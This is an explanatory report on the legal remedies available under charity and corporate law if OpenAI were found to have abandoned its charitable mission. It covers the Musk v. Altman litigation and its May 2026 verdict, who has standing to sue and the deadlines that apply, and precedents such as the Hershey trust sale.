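# What a court could order if an AI lab abandoned its charitable mission

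## What did OpenAI promise, and what has a court been asked to order?

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity whose stated aim was to develop artificial intelligence safely and for everyone's benefit. Most of its work now takes place in a for-profit business, OpenAI Group PBC (the company), which investors valued at about $852 billion in March 2026. The charity, a Delaware nonprofit corporation founded as OpenAI, Inc., is now called the OpenAI Foundation (the Foundation). It owns a minority of the company's shares and appoints the company's board. Critics, above all the co-founder and early donor Elon Musk, allege that the people in charge abandoned the charity's mission. OpenAI denies this.

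A court that sided with OpenAI's critics would have to choose among the many remedies in charity law, from halting a transaction to replacing directors. As of December 2026, no court has ordered any of these remedies or found that OpenAI abandoned its mission. The only trial on the question, in *Musk v. Altman*, ended in May 2026 with a finding that Musk had sued too late.

### What a charity's purpose binds it to

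A charity's directors have less freedom than those of a business, who may drop one product for another whenever they see more money in it. The charity's founding document states a purpose, and donors give and governments forgo tax because of that purpose. The directors must then use the charity's property for that purpose and may not divide the proceeds among themselves. They are fiduciaries, people who must act loyally for another person or purpose.

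Under OpenAI's certificate of incorporation of December 2015, the corporation's purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of artificial intelligence technology. The technology was to benefit the public, the corporation was to seek to open-source it when applicable, and nobody was to use the corporation for private gain. The commitment to safety comes from what the founders told donors and the public, and from a charter OpenAI published in 2018, rather than from the certificate's purpose clause, so it is easier to dispute how far that commitment binds anyone.

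American charities mostly take one of two legal forms. In a charitable trust, trustees hold property that they must use for a stated charitable purpose, and usually only a court can change that purpose. A nonprofit corporation owns its property as any corporation does, and its directors work under the looser standards of corporate law, which let them borrow, set up subsidiaries and, with the required votes, amend the founding document. Those standards alone would let a corporation raise money for one cause and then vote to switch to another. California's courts prevented this by treating the assets of a corporation formed only for charitable purposes as subject to a trust for the purposes in its articles. In a 1977 appeal, the corporation that owned Queen of Angels Hospital in Los Angeles had leased it out and planned to spend much of the rent on outpatient clinics. The clinics were also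 charitable, but the articles committed the corporation to running a hospital, and the court held that it could not abandon that purpose for another charitable one.

California's statutes also apply the language of charitable trusts to nonprofit corporations. In *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, Musk (2026) relied on section 5142 of the Corporations Code, which is part of the state's nonprofit corporation law but refers to remedying "a breach of a charitable trust". California's rules may not fully apply to the Foundation, a Delaware corporation, because Delaware law governs its internal affairs, though California asserts authority over charitable assets held in the state.

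Arguments about OpenAI often confuse two kinds of trust. One covers everything the Foundation owns and arises from its founding document. The other covers a particular gift and exists only if the donor attached conditions definite enough to create it. Musk's case at trial rested on the second kind, allegedly created by his own donations of $38 million, as Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reported. A ruling that his gifts carried no conditions would defeat his case, but the Foundation would still be bound by its own stated purpose.

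Damages are money, usually measured by what the claimant lost, and in federal court either side can generally have a jury decide them. Equitable relief covers the other orders a judge may give, such as to stop doing something, hand over particular property, or leave an office. The judge may refuse it, for instance because the claimant waited too long or behaved badly in the same matter. When a charity departs from its purpose, there may be no individual with a loss to measure, so most of the orders that would matter here are equitable.

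Disgorgement is an order to give up the profit from a wrong, regardless of how much the victim lost. It can be either a legal or an equitable remedy, and Musk's lawyers have described it as both. According to OpenAI's (2026) reply to his notice, they argued before trial that the disgorgement he wanted was legal, because he sought a money judgment for a benefit the defendants had received from him. In April he asked for it again as equitable relief, payable to the charity.

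### From charity to public benefit corporation

By 2017 the founders had concluded they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. Musk wanted control of it, the others refused, and he left the board in 2018, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). In 2019 OpenAI set up what AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* calls a "capped-profit" structure. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the charity, which kept control. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023.

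OpenAI took its third form on October 28, 2025, when it completed the transaction this report calls the 2025 recapitalization. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns, and ordinary shares replaced the capped interests. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft held 27 percent afterward, worth around $135 billion. According to The American Bazaar, the Foundation held 26 percent, and current and former employees and other investors together held 47 percent.

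Those percentages are from October 2025 and have almost certainly changed. In March 2026 the company raised another $122 billion at a valuation of about $852 billion including the new money, according to the Daiwa Institute of Research (2026). If that round consisted entirely of new shares and the Foundation bought none, its stake would have fallen from 26 percent to about 22 percent. At the trial, defense lawyers valued the Foundation's stake at roughly $200 billion, a little over 23 percent of $852 billion, which also suggests a decline.

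The Foundation controls the company through its power to appoint the company's board, so its control does not depend on the size of its holding. It is less clear whether anyone would use that power against the company. At the end of the trial, Local News Matters noted that the two boards were identical except for one person, and considered it only a theoretical possibility that the Foundation's board would overrule the company's. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had both examined the deal before it closed. OpenAI says in its filings that they approved it, but California's formal position is that it did not object, on the terms of a memorandum of understanding of October 27, 2025 (the California agreement).

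### Was the mission abandoned?

Musk's case begins with promises made in messages that came out in evidence, which Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) recounts. In 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, asked Musk for $30 million over five years. Musk replied that governance was critical and that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely. Musk's lawyers argued that after 2019 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, treated the charity as a shell, moved its staff and intellectual property into the for-profit arm, and gave up on open-sourcing and safety with Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. As evidence of private gain, they pointed to Brockman's $30 billion stake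 and to the more than $1.65 billion of shares Altman owned in other companies, including the chipmaker Cerebras, that had since signed multibillion-dollar deals with OpenAI.

OpenAI denies that it made the promises or abandoned its mission. It argued that it never promised Musk it would remain a nonprofit and that his money came with no conditions and gave him no control, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*, a running summary of the case. Its lawyers told the jury that Musk had supported a for-profit subsidiary and objected only when he could not run it, and that he sued as a competitor, having since founded the AI company xAI. The Decoder (2026) reported that they also said the restructuring was necessary to keep up with Google DeepMind in an expensive race. OpenAI says its mission continues under a Foundation that still controls the company and is among the richest charities in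 the world.

Musk's own expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, gave OpenAI a good argument in defense of the 2025 recapitalization. He testified before trial that his concern was with earlier restructurings, not with that transaction itself. The Foundation's wealth is a weaker argument. It shows that the charity received something valuable for what it gave up, but under the reasoning of the Queen of Angels case, a charity can grow rich and still have abandoned its purpose. The 2015 messages show that Musk cared about how the charity would be run, but they are much less clear about whether he made his gifts on the condition that it stay a nonprofit permanently.

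Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard the case in federal court in Oakland. In January 2026 she refused to dismiss Musk's claim that false promises had induced him to donate, saying there was "plenty of evidence" to take to a jury. During the trial she repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence on AI safety, and said the case concerned an alleged breach of charitable trust, not the risks of AI. Three weeks of testimony therefore produced little evidence on whether OpenAI builds its systems less carefully than it promised.

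### The five orders Musk requested

In January 2026 Musk had named one principal remedy, the disgorgement of more than $100 billion by the Foundation to himself. A lawsuit brought in the name of a charity's mission would thus have taken money from the charity. On April 7, less than three weeks before trial, he changed course. He would seek nothing for his own benefit, his amended notice stated, and if he proved his claims he would ask the judge for five things:

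1. A permanent injunction holding the Foundation, the company and any successor to the founding commitments, which Musk listed as safety-first development, open research and the broad benefit of humanity. Future product releases, capital raises and corporate transactions that touched on those commitments would stay under the court's supervision, and the court could punish violations as contempt.
2. The removal of Altman from the Foundation's board, and of both Altman and Brockman as officers of the company.
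3. The surrender to the Foundation of all equity and other personal financial benefits that Altman and Brockman had obtained from the for-profit operations, including any profits from self-dealing.
4. Disgorgement to the Foundation of all other gains made at its expense, Microsoft's included.
5. An order unwinding the for-profit conversion, that is, reversing it and returning the parties as far as possible to where they stood before, so that OpenAI would again operate as a charity. Musk called this the most fundamental of the five.

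The requested orders have somewhat different aims. An injunction would keep the PBC in place and subject its conduct to court supervision for as long as the court was willing to continue it, while unwinding would eliminate the PBC. The orders against Altman and Brockman would change who runs the business and who profits from it, but not its legal form.

OpenAI answered three days later that nearly all of this was new. It said that Musk had not asked for it in his complaint, that the parties had gathered no evidence on it, and that the court had already ruled he could not sue on the charity's behalf. It argued that the supervision he wanted would have a federal court managing a Delaware nonprofit indefinitely, in place of the two attorneys general. It added that unwinding the deal, which had closed six months earlier, would disrupt everyone who had arranged their affairs around it. The objection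 to the timing of Musk's April filing had force, because his lawyers had told the judge in March that he sought the same remedy on all four claims then set for trial. But that objection would not apply to another claimant who asked for the same orders in good time.

### The verdict of May 2026

Musk started with 26 claims. He dropped fraud two days before the trial opened on April 27, which left breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that one should in fairness return) and, against Microsoft alone, aiding and abetting the breach. Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* reported that the judge split the trial into a liability phase and, if necessary, a remedies phase, and made the jury advisory. An advisory jury gives its opinion on the facts, but the judge decides the case.

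After 11 days of live testimony from more than 20 witnesses, the nine jurors began deliberating on the morning of May 18. Judge Gonzalez Rogers started hearing argument on remedies while they deliberated, but they reached a verdict in less than two hours. They unanimously found that both claims against OpenAI and its executives were brought after the three-year limit, and the claim against Microsoft failed along with them. Because the jurors answered only the questions about timing, they did not decide whether a charitable trust existed or whether anyone had breached it. They also did not decide OpenAI's defense that Musk should be barred from relief because he had tried to hire away its employees for a rival business. Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted the finding, dismissed the claims from the bench, and ended the remedies hearing without granting any of the five orders.

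She told the parties that a brief written ruling would follow. That ruling matters more than the verdict because an appeal has to be about the judge's own findings and reasons. An advisory jury's findings technically have "no standing" with an appeal court, the law professor Shari Diamond told Bloomberg Law (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026). On the day of the verdict, Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, and complained that he had lost on a "calendar technicality". *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the judge had already suggested Musk would struggle on appeal, because the date by which he should have sued is a question of fact, and appeal courts rarely disturb a trial judge's view of the facts.

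Musk would also normally have to wait to appeal until the trial court resolved the remaining claims and counterclaims in the lawsuit. Steven Molo, his lead trial lawyer, said in May that he expected to ask the judge for permission to appeal sooner. A successful appeal would only lift the time bar. Musk would still have to prove that there was a trust and that OpenAI broke it before a judge considered his five requests again.

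## Who can ask a court for a remedy, and how late?

Musk sued on August 5, 2024, as a past donor who had left OpenAI's board six years earlier. He lost three claims before trial because of that status, and the claims that reached the jury because he sued too late. Someone else making the same allegations might do better, because deadlines and standing (the legal right to bring a particular claim or ask for a particular remedy) differ from one claimant to the next.

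California's *Corporations Code section 5142* allows a lawsuit for breach of a charitable trust by the corporation itself, a member acting in the corporation's name, an officer, a director or the attorney general. Anyone with a reversionary, contractual or property interest in the trust's assets can also sue. A reversionary interest is a right to get property back if a condition fails. The attorney general can also grant the right to sue to a private person, known as a relator, who would not otherwise have it.

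Any of these claimants may ask a judge to stop the breach, correct it, award damages or order another remedy. Under section 5142, however, a court may cancel a contract or block its performance only if every party to the contract is in the case, no party gave value in good faith without actual notice of the trust restriction, and the result would be fair.

OpenAI argued that section 5142 did not apply to it as a Delaware corporation. Gonzalez Rogers (2026) disagreed in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets, had its main office and activities, and had allegedly committed the breach in California. Her ruling does not bind the state courts of California or Delaware, so OpenAI could raise the argument again against another claimant.

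### The two attorneys general

California's attorney general has the widest choice of claims. *Government Code section 12598*, part of the state act on supervising charities that begins at section 12580, gives the attorney general primary responsibility for making charities comply with their articles and for protecting their assets. The attorney general can use common-law powers as well as the Corporations Code, the Probate Code and unfair competition law, and can ask a court to remove directors. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that the state's November 2026 lawsuit against the Foundation and the company was based on unfair competition and public nuisance.

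If the state wins a charity case, it can also recover its legal and expert costs. The judge divides those costs between the charity and the individual defendants as seems fair, so the Foundation might have to pay for part of a lawsuit meant to protect it.

Under California *Government Code section 12591*, no court may modify or terminate a charitable trust unless the attorney general is a party. So Musk and OpenAI could not have settled their case by agreeing between themselves to rewrite the trust's purposes.

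In Delaware, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit corporation. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identified OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity", none of whom could sue on that basis alone. Attorney General Kathy Jennings set several conditions for not objecting to the recapitalization, including that the Foundation keep the sole power to appoint the company's directors and that she receive advance notice of significant changes in governance. If OpenAI breached those conditions, she would have a complaint that no donor or shareholder has.

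Both offices' involvement in the deal would make it harder for them to challenge it now. Jennings reviewed it for more than a year, with an independent financial adviser, and coordinated with California. If either attorney general asked a court to undo the recapitalization, OpenAI would ask what had changed since October 2025, or what it had concealed. That objection would be weaker against a claim about later conduct, or about the transactions of 2019 to 2023.

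### Directors, officers and the Foundation itself

Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year, the state's supreme court heard *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*. Three trustees of a Los Angeles college that trained osteopaths had sued to stop the other 23 from turning it into a conventional medical school. The 23 trustees argued that the Corporations Code left enforcement to the attorney general alone.

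Justice Traynor rejected the argument and let the three trustees proceed. He saw no reason why others should not supplement the attorney general's power. Letting trustees sue did not raise the usual worry about harassing lawsuits from the public, because trustees are few and already have a duty to manage the charity's affairs. Section 5142 now expressly lists directors and officers.

A director's right to sue would be of little use if the majority could end the lawsuit by ending her term on the board. In *Turner v. Victoria* (Guerrero, 2023), a director of a San Diego foundation sued her colleagues and then lost her seat. The court of appeal held that she could not continue the suit under sections 5142 and 5233, the second of which deals with transactions in which a director has a financial interest. The California Supreme Court reversed, holding that a director who brings such a case need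 not remain a director to pursue it (Justia, *Turner v. Victoria*).

The decision protects a director who is in office on the day of filing. It did not help Musk or his co-plaintiff Shivon Zilis, a close Musk adviser who had left OpenAI's board in March 2023.

A single dissenting member of the Foundation's board could therefore do what Musk could not, but such a member may be hard to find because the two boards overlap so much. One of the Delaware conditions was that within a year at least two of the Foundation's directors must not be on the company's board. One of the two is the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, a post that Zico Kolter held at the time of the deal. The chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives the same information as its directors, so the chair would be better placed than anyone else outside that board to see or prove a breach.

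A dissenting director would probably find it easier to sue in California than in Delaware. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), Delaware's supreme court refused to let a director who owned no stock sue on a corporation's behalf. That case concerned an ordinary business, and a judge might treat a charity differently, but California's section 5142 clearly allows a director to sue wherever it applies.

The Foundation could also sue in its own name. Its claims would be the largest, because any property wrongly taken from the charity belonged to the Foundation, and nobody could dispute its standing. But its board would have to vote to sue its own members or the executives they appointed, which is unlikely without new directors.

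### How a past donor got to trial

Section 5142 does not mention donors. Musk got to trial because the judge treated him as a settlor (the person who creates a trust) and as someone with a special interest in seeing the trust carried out.

The American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and judges, publishes Restatements that summarize the law and that courts often follow. Its 1959 Restatement of trusts expressly denied settlors the right to enforce a charitable trust, but the 2012 version expressly granted it. OpenAI argued that California had adopted the old rule in *Holt* and never the new one. Gonzalez Rogers replied that California courts regularly consult the updated version and had let donors sue even before it appeared.

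Her main example was *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005). A donor had endowed a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA, on terms that would move the gift to another California medical school if UCLA did not meet the conditions. The donor complained that UCLA had taken the money without appointing a qualified person. UCLA answered that only the attorney general could sue. The court held that the attorney general's power did not prevent the donor from suing to enforce the terms of its own gift.

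Musk's position was weaker than the UCLA donor's in one respect, because the UCLA gift had written conditions. Gonzalez Rogers noted in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) that Musk had emails but no contract or gift document. She called the existence of a trust a "toss-up", though she accepted his standing, in a footnote, "given the modern trend". At trial she told the jury that a gift for a charity's general purposes creates no trust. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman week 3 analysis* (2026), she gave the example that a gift to a hospital for research on a particular disease would create a trust, but a gift to the hospital generally would not.

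OpenAI also objected that Musk had not given it the money directly. Much of it came through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a sponsoring charity that legally owns the money while the donor only recommends where it should go. In *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that a donor could not sue over the fees on such an account. Gonzalez Rogers found the comparison unconvincing because Musk was suing the charity that received the gifts, and the funds had followed his recommendations. She wrote that a contrary ruling would make a large number of charitable trusts harder to enforce.

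Her reading of California law is reasonable, but a higher court could disagree. In *Holt*, Traynor said that donors who direct how their gifts are used have an interest in the trust, but he said it in passing, in a case brought by trustees.

### Did asking for money for the charity make the claim derivative?

In a derivative claim, someone else sues on an organization's behalf, and any recovery goes to the organization. Musk and Zilis began with three such claims. In March 2025 the judge dismissed the first, which alleged self-dealing under section 5233. Only the corporation, its members, directors and officers, California's attorney general, and anyone he grants relator status can sue under that section, and being a former member was not enough. Musk and Zilis had asked the attorney general for relator status, but he had not replied.

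In May, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025) dismissed the other two claims for the same reason. One accused Altman and Brockman of breaching their duties to the charity, and the other accused Microsoft and OpenAI's for-profit entities of helping them. Directors owe their duties to the charity, so a claim for breach belongs to the charity. Gonzalez Rogers did not dismiss the charitable trust claim because Musk had brought it in his own right, as a donor with standing can when suing over the terms of a gift.

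That line became harder to maintain in April 2026, when Musk announced that everything he won should go to the charity. OpenAI responded that recovering money for the nonprofit was "the definition of a derivative action" and therefore barred.

OpenAI's reasoning does not fit section 5142 well as a general rule. The section lists a member suing in the corporation's name separately from a person with an interest in the trust's assets, and it gives both the same remedies. It does not require the second kind of claimant to keep the money. That requirement would make little sense for a charitable trust, where correcting a breach usually means returning property to its charitable use. The UCLA donor could not have got its gift back under the agreement, since the money would have gone to another medical school. On OpenAI's reasoning, Musk would have had standing to seek $100 billion from the Foundation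 for himself, as he proposed in January, but not to seek payments into it from Microsoft or Altman.

OpenAI's objection is much stronger against the scale of what Musk requested. Section 5142 covers people with an interest in "the assets subject to such charitable trust". If Musk created a trust, it held his $38 million and whatever that money became. Altman's and Brockman's gains from self-dealing, or Microsoft's returns, would be the Foundation's to recover unless Musk could connect them to his gifts. He could argue that his donations seeded everything that followed. Without that connection, he would be using section 5142 to pursue the same self-dealing claim he had already lost under section 5233. OpenAI made a similar point about his request to remove Altman from the Foundation's board, since section 5223 does not allow former donors or former directors to seek removal.

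It is also debatable whether Musk belonged on the section 5142 list, because OpenAI had long since spent his money. Gonzalez Rogers relied on his special interest and on an "arguable quasi-contractual interest", a looser connection than the section's wording suggests. These objections would come up again if Musk won his appeal.

### Shareholders of the company, and everyone else

The company has its own public purpose, but Delaware law severely restricts who can enforce it. Section 365 of the state's General Corporation Law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated public benefit. Under section 367, only shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of the shares can sue over that balance. At the company's March 2026 valuation, 2 percent is worth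 about $17 billion.

For a company listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold for bringing the claim is 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A public offering would therefore open the claim to many more investors. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) noted that the verdict could clear the way for such an offering.

The Foundation and Microsoft each own far more than 2 percent. Microsoft has little reason to complain that directors paid too much attention to profit. The Foundation would have a reason, but it would be suing a board that it appointed and that consists largely of its own directors. Even a willing shareholder would have a lot to prove, because a director's decision about the balance satisfies the law if it was informed and disinterested and at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

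Safety may be an exception to the 2 percent rule. As a condition of Delaware's non-objection, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide safety and security questions. A shareholder could argue that the rule doesn't cover a lawsuit over that duty because the duty involves no balancing. The wording of section 367 leaves room for this argument, but it would be new.

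Members of the public cannot enforce the company's purpose, since section 365 also provides that its directors owe them no duty based on their interest in the public benefit. They cannot enforce the Foundation's purpose either, unless they fit one of the categories in section 5142 or have some other special interest. Expertise on OpenAI does not help. In 2025 the judge in Musk's case refused to accept a brief from former OpenAI employees, saying that it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the law. An outsider can send evidence to an attorney general or apply for relator status, but the attorney general decides whether to act on the evidence or grant the application.

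### When the clock started for Musk

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Each period began when he knew, or should have known, that he had a claim. He filed his complaint on August 5, 2024, so Piedmont Exedra gave the cut-off dates as August 5, 2021 for the trust claim and August 5, 2022 for unjust enrichment. MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict* (2026) summarized the verdict form as using August 2021 for both. Microsoft became a defendant later, so its cut-off was November 14, 2021.

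OpenAI therefore had to show that Musk had learned enough before August 2021, and it had plenty of material:

- Musk testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled".
- In August 2018, Altman sent him draft terms for a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP. Musk did not reply.
- OpenAI announced the new entity in March 2019, and Musk asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in it.
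- Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019.
- In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".
- Microsoft invested another $2 billion in March 2021.

Musk answered that none of this was a breach, or at least none that he could have recognized. By his account, OpenAI changed gradually, and he understood what was happening only in January 2023, when Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in a deal his lawyer called a "horse of a different color". The deal gave Microsoft wider rights to OpenAI's technology and a claim on up to $60 billion of profit, with that limit rising by 20 percent a year from 2025.

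Some evidence supported this. Altman had told Musk in March 2019 that investors in the capped-profit company "should never expect a profit". According to the judge's January 2026 summary of the evidence, nothing suggested that Altman had also told him that the cap was above $250 billion, or that the charity had transferred substantially all of its intellectual property to the for-profit arm. She considered the dispute close enough to leave to a jury.

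The timing defense was awkward for both sides. OpenAI argued that it had done nothing wrong and that Musk should have noticed any wrongdoing years earlier. Musk had to call the 2023 deal looting while treating the similar, smaller deals of 2019 and 2021 as harmless. OpenAI and Microsoft also argued that the charity had spent his donations years before the cut-off, Law360 reported. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters afterward that the jury's finding on timing was substantive and that Musk had held the claims back to use against a competitor. Even if the finding was substantive, it does not bind an attorney general who was not a party.

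### What was still open in December 2026

California gives its attorney general much longer. Under California's *Government Code section 12596*, the state has ten years from the time a claim accrues to enforce a charitable trust or recover a charity's property. The period covers claims against the charity, its directors and officers, and anyone holding property in trust for charity. It also covers claims against people who help directors breach their duties, who could include an investor such as Microsoft. *California Civil Code § 2224.5* sets the same period for the state's claims to property that somebody has wrongfully obtained or kept.

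The table shows when each period ends if it started on the date of the event. A claimant who could not have known of a breach until later might have more time.

| Event | Unjust enrichment (2 years) | Breach of charitable trust (3 years) | California attorney general (10 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI LP announced, March 2019 | Ended March 2021 | Ended March 2022 | March 2029 |
| Microsoft's $1 billion, July 2019 | Ended July 2021 | Ended July 2022 | July 2029 |
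| Microsoft's $2 billion, March 2021 | Ended March 2023 | Ended March 2024 | March 2031 |
| Microsoft's $10 billion, January 2023 | Ended January 2025 | Ended January 2026 | January 2033 |
| 2025 recapitalization, October 2025 | October 2027 | October 2028 | October 2035 |

In December 2026, California's attorney general would be the only claimant who could clearly still sue over all of these events, including the original transfer of the charity's staff and technology.

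If a director or officer of the Foundation sued now, only claims over the 2025 recapitalization and later events would safely meet the filing deadline. The same is true if the Foundation itself sued, except that some courts pause the deadline while the alleged wrongdoers control a corporation's board, reasoning that they will not sue themselves. A new board might use that rule to sue over events as far back as 2019.

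Musk's existing case keeps its 2024 filing date, so a successful appeal could revive his claim about the 2023 deal. Another donor would need to file a new lawsuit, which would be too late to challenge that deal unless the donor had good reason not to know about it. Either could still try to challenge the recapitalization, but OpenAI would reply that the recapitalization only completed a change they had known about for years.

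Shareholders still have time to sue. The PBC was formed in October 2025, and Delaware courts usually allow about three years for claims that directors breached their duties. Delaware's attorney general would also be well within that period if she challenged the recapitalization. It is less certain whether a court would apply the same limit to her if she challenged the earlier deals.

Even when a claimant files in time, a judge can refuse equitable relief under laches, a doctrine that applies when the claimant delayed unreasonably while others relied on the existing state of affairs. OpenAI pointed out that Musk knew the terms of the recapitalization in September 2025, made no attempt to stop it, and did not ask to unwind it until April 2026. Judges are less willing to apply laches to a government that is protecting the public. But if a state waited until 2029 to challenge the 2019 transfer,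 reversing it would disturb ten years of investments, and the judge could decide that money was a fairer remedy.

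## Could a court block or reverse the conversion?

Before a charity's deal closes, a judge can stop it by ordering the parties to wait. To reverse it after closing, the judge would have to cancel shares, return or convert investors' money, and rewrite contracts, and many of the shareholders and contract parties would not be in the case. In November 2024, Musk asked the federal court in Oakland to stop OpenAI's conversion, but the court refused. In April 2026, more than five months after the 2025 recapitalization closed, he asked the same court to reverse it.

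### What a claimant must show to stop a deal

A preliminary injunction keeps things as they are until trial. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the US Supreme Court required a claimant to show four things:

- it will probably win at trial;
- without the order it will probably suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later payment could not repair;
- the balance of hardship between the two sides favors it;
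- the order would serve the public interest.

The Ninth Circuit also lets a strong showing on one requirement make up for a weaker showing on another. A claimant that raises only "serious questions" about the merits can still get an injunction if the balance of hardships tips sharply in its favor and it meets the other two requirements, which are that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm and that the injunction is in the public interest.

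A private claimant must normally also post security to compensate the other side if the injunction turns out to be a mistake. Judges have wide discretion over the amount, but it could be very large if the company is raising tens of billions of dollars. California state courts do not require security from the state.

A court can grant a permanent injunction after trial, once the claimant has proved the breach and not merely shown that it is likely. The claimant must also persuade the judge that money would not be an adequate remedy. If the conversion has already closed, a prohibition does little, and the claimant needs an order to undo it.

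### Why the judge refused in March 2025

Only one of the four requests in Musk's motion was based on charitable trust law. In it, he asked the court to forbid any step toward turning the charity into a for-profit and any transfer of its important assets. Two others were based on antitrust law and the fourth on alleged self-dealing. Those three failed because Musk and his co-plaintiffs lacked evidence or standing. At a three-hour hearing in February, the judge had criticized his filings as vague and broad, according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025).

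On the charity request, Gonzalez Rogers was uncertain whether Musk's donations had created a trust. The emails partly supported him. In September 2017 he told his co-founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. But OpenAI produced evidence that Musk had himself considered turning it into a for-profit. The judge called the emails "highly suggestive" but not enough for an injunction.

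In her order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, she then considered what would follow if a trust did exist, and sided with Musk on every point. Preventing a breach would be in the public interest, because OpenAI's certificate of incorporation ruled out private gain. The balance of hardship would favor Musk, because Altman and Brockman had promised not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. The harm would be irreparable, because the public had subsidized the charity through tax deductions and could not recover that money once it had financed a for-profit business. She saw nothing unfair in temporarily freezing OpenAI's corporate form, provided the trial came quickly.

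On February 10, six days after the hearing, Musk and a group of investors offered to buy all of OpenAI's assets for $97.4 billion. OpenAI said the offer contradicted his claim that nobody should be allowed to transfer the assets. Gonzalez Rogers did not need this point to decide the motion, but she wrote that the offer undermined Musk's claim of irreparable harm.

Commentators disagreed about how much the order revealed. Joseph Grundfest of Stanford took it to mean that there might well be a charitable trust and a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan, but that the judge needed more evidence, according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025). Others said that she was sympathetic to Musk on almost everything except his standing. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputed that reading.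 The order supports the post, since Gonzalez Rogers accepted Musk's standing for the purposes of the motion and doubted whether the trust existed. Everything she said in his favor about harm and fairness depended on the trust's existence, which he had yet to prove.

Another judge might have granted the injunction on the same evidence. A "toss-up" seems to qualify as a serious question, which could have been enough for an injunction under the Ninth Circuit's more flexible test if the hardship tipped sharply toward Musk. Gonzalez Rogers treated the hardship as depending on whether a trust existed, so she never decided whether it tipped sharply toward him.

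The judge offered a fall 2025 trial on the conversion, but it did not begin until six months after the recapitalization closed. OpenAI had also changed the plan by then. After negotiating with the two attorneys general, it added terms confirming that the Foundation would stay in control. No court has ruled on a request to stop the deal that closed.

### Charities that courts stopped in time

In 2002, Pennsylvania's attorney general blocked a much larger sale than any hospital case has involved. Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, had left most of his fortune, including the controlling shares in his company, to a school for orphans. The school's trustees held 77 percent of the votes and decided to sell their shares to diversify. Wrigley, the chewing gum company, offered $12.5 billion, according to Fortune (2016). On September 4, Judge Warren Morgan ordered the trustees not to commit to any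 sale until he had decided whether it needed the court's approval.

Morgan required less of the attorney general than Gonzalez Rogers required of Musk. The appeal ruling, *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (Colins, 2002), upheld Morgan's view that raising "substantial legal questions" was enough if the case met the other requirements. He was especially concerned about finality, and thought it would be easier to put a broken egg back together than to undo a completed sale. Final bids were due within two or three weeks, and the trustees could have signed a contract a day or two later. He also kept the order narrow so that the bidding could continue while he considered the case.

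The trustees abandoned the sale within weeks, before Morgan reached a final decision. He had predicted that a delay would not discourage bidders, but the temporary order was enough to end the deal. Convenience Store News' *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board* reported that Morgan then lifted the injunction as moot, but ordered the trust to notify the attorney general promptly if it ever planned to sell control again.

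Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, estimated that stopping the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth. Hershey's share price had jumped from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the plan, and it fell to $65.00 after the trustees gave up. Klick and Sitkoff also noted that the attorney general was running for governor at the time. If the trust owned about a third of the company, its share of the loss was around $900 million, which could have gone to the school. But the attorney general had asked Morgan to protect jobs and the town that Hershey had built around his factory, which share prices did not measure. Morgan also doubted that Hershey would have wanted the trust to give up control.

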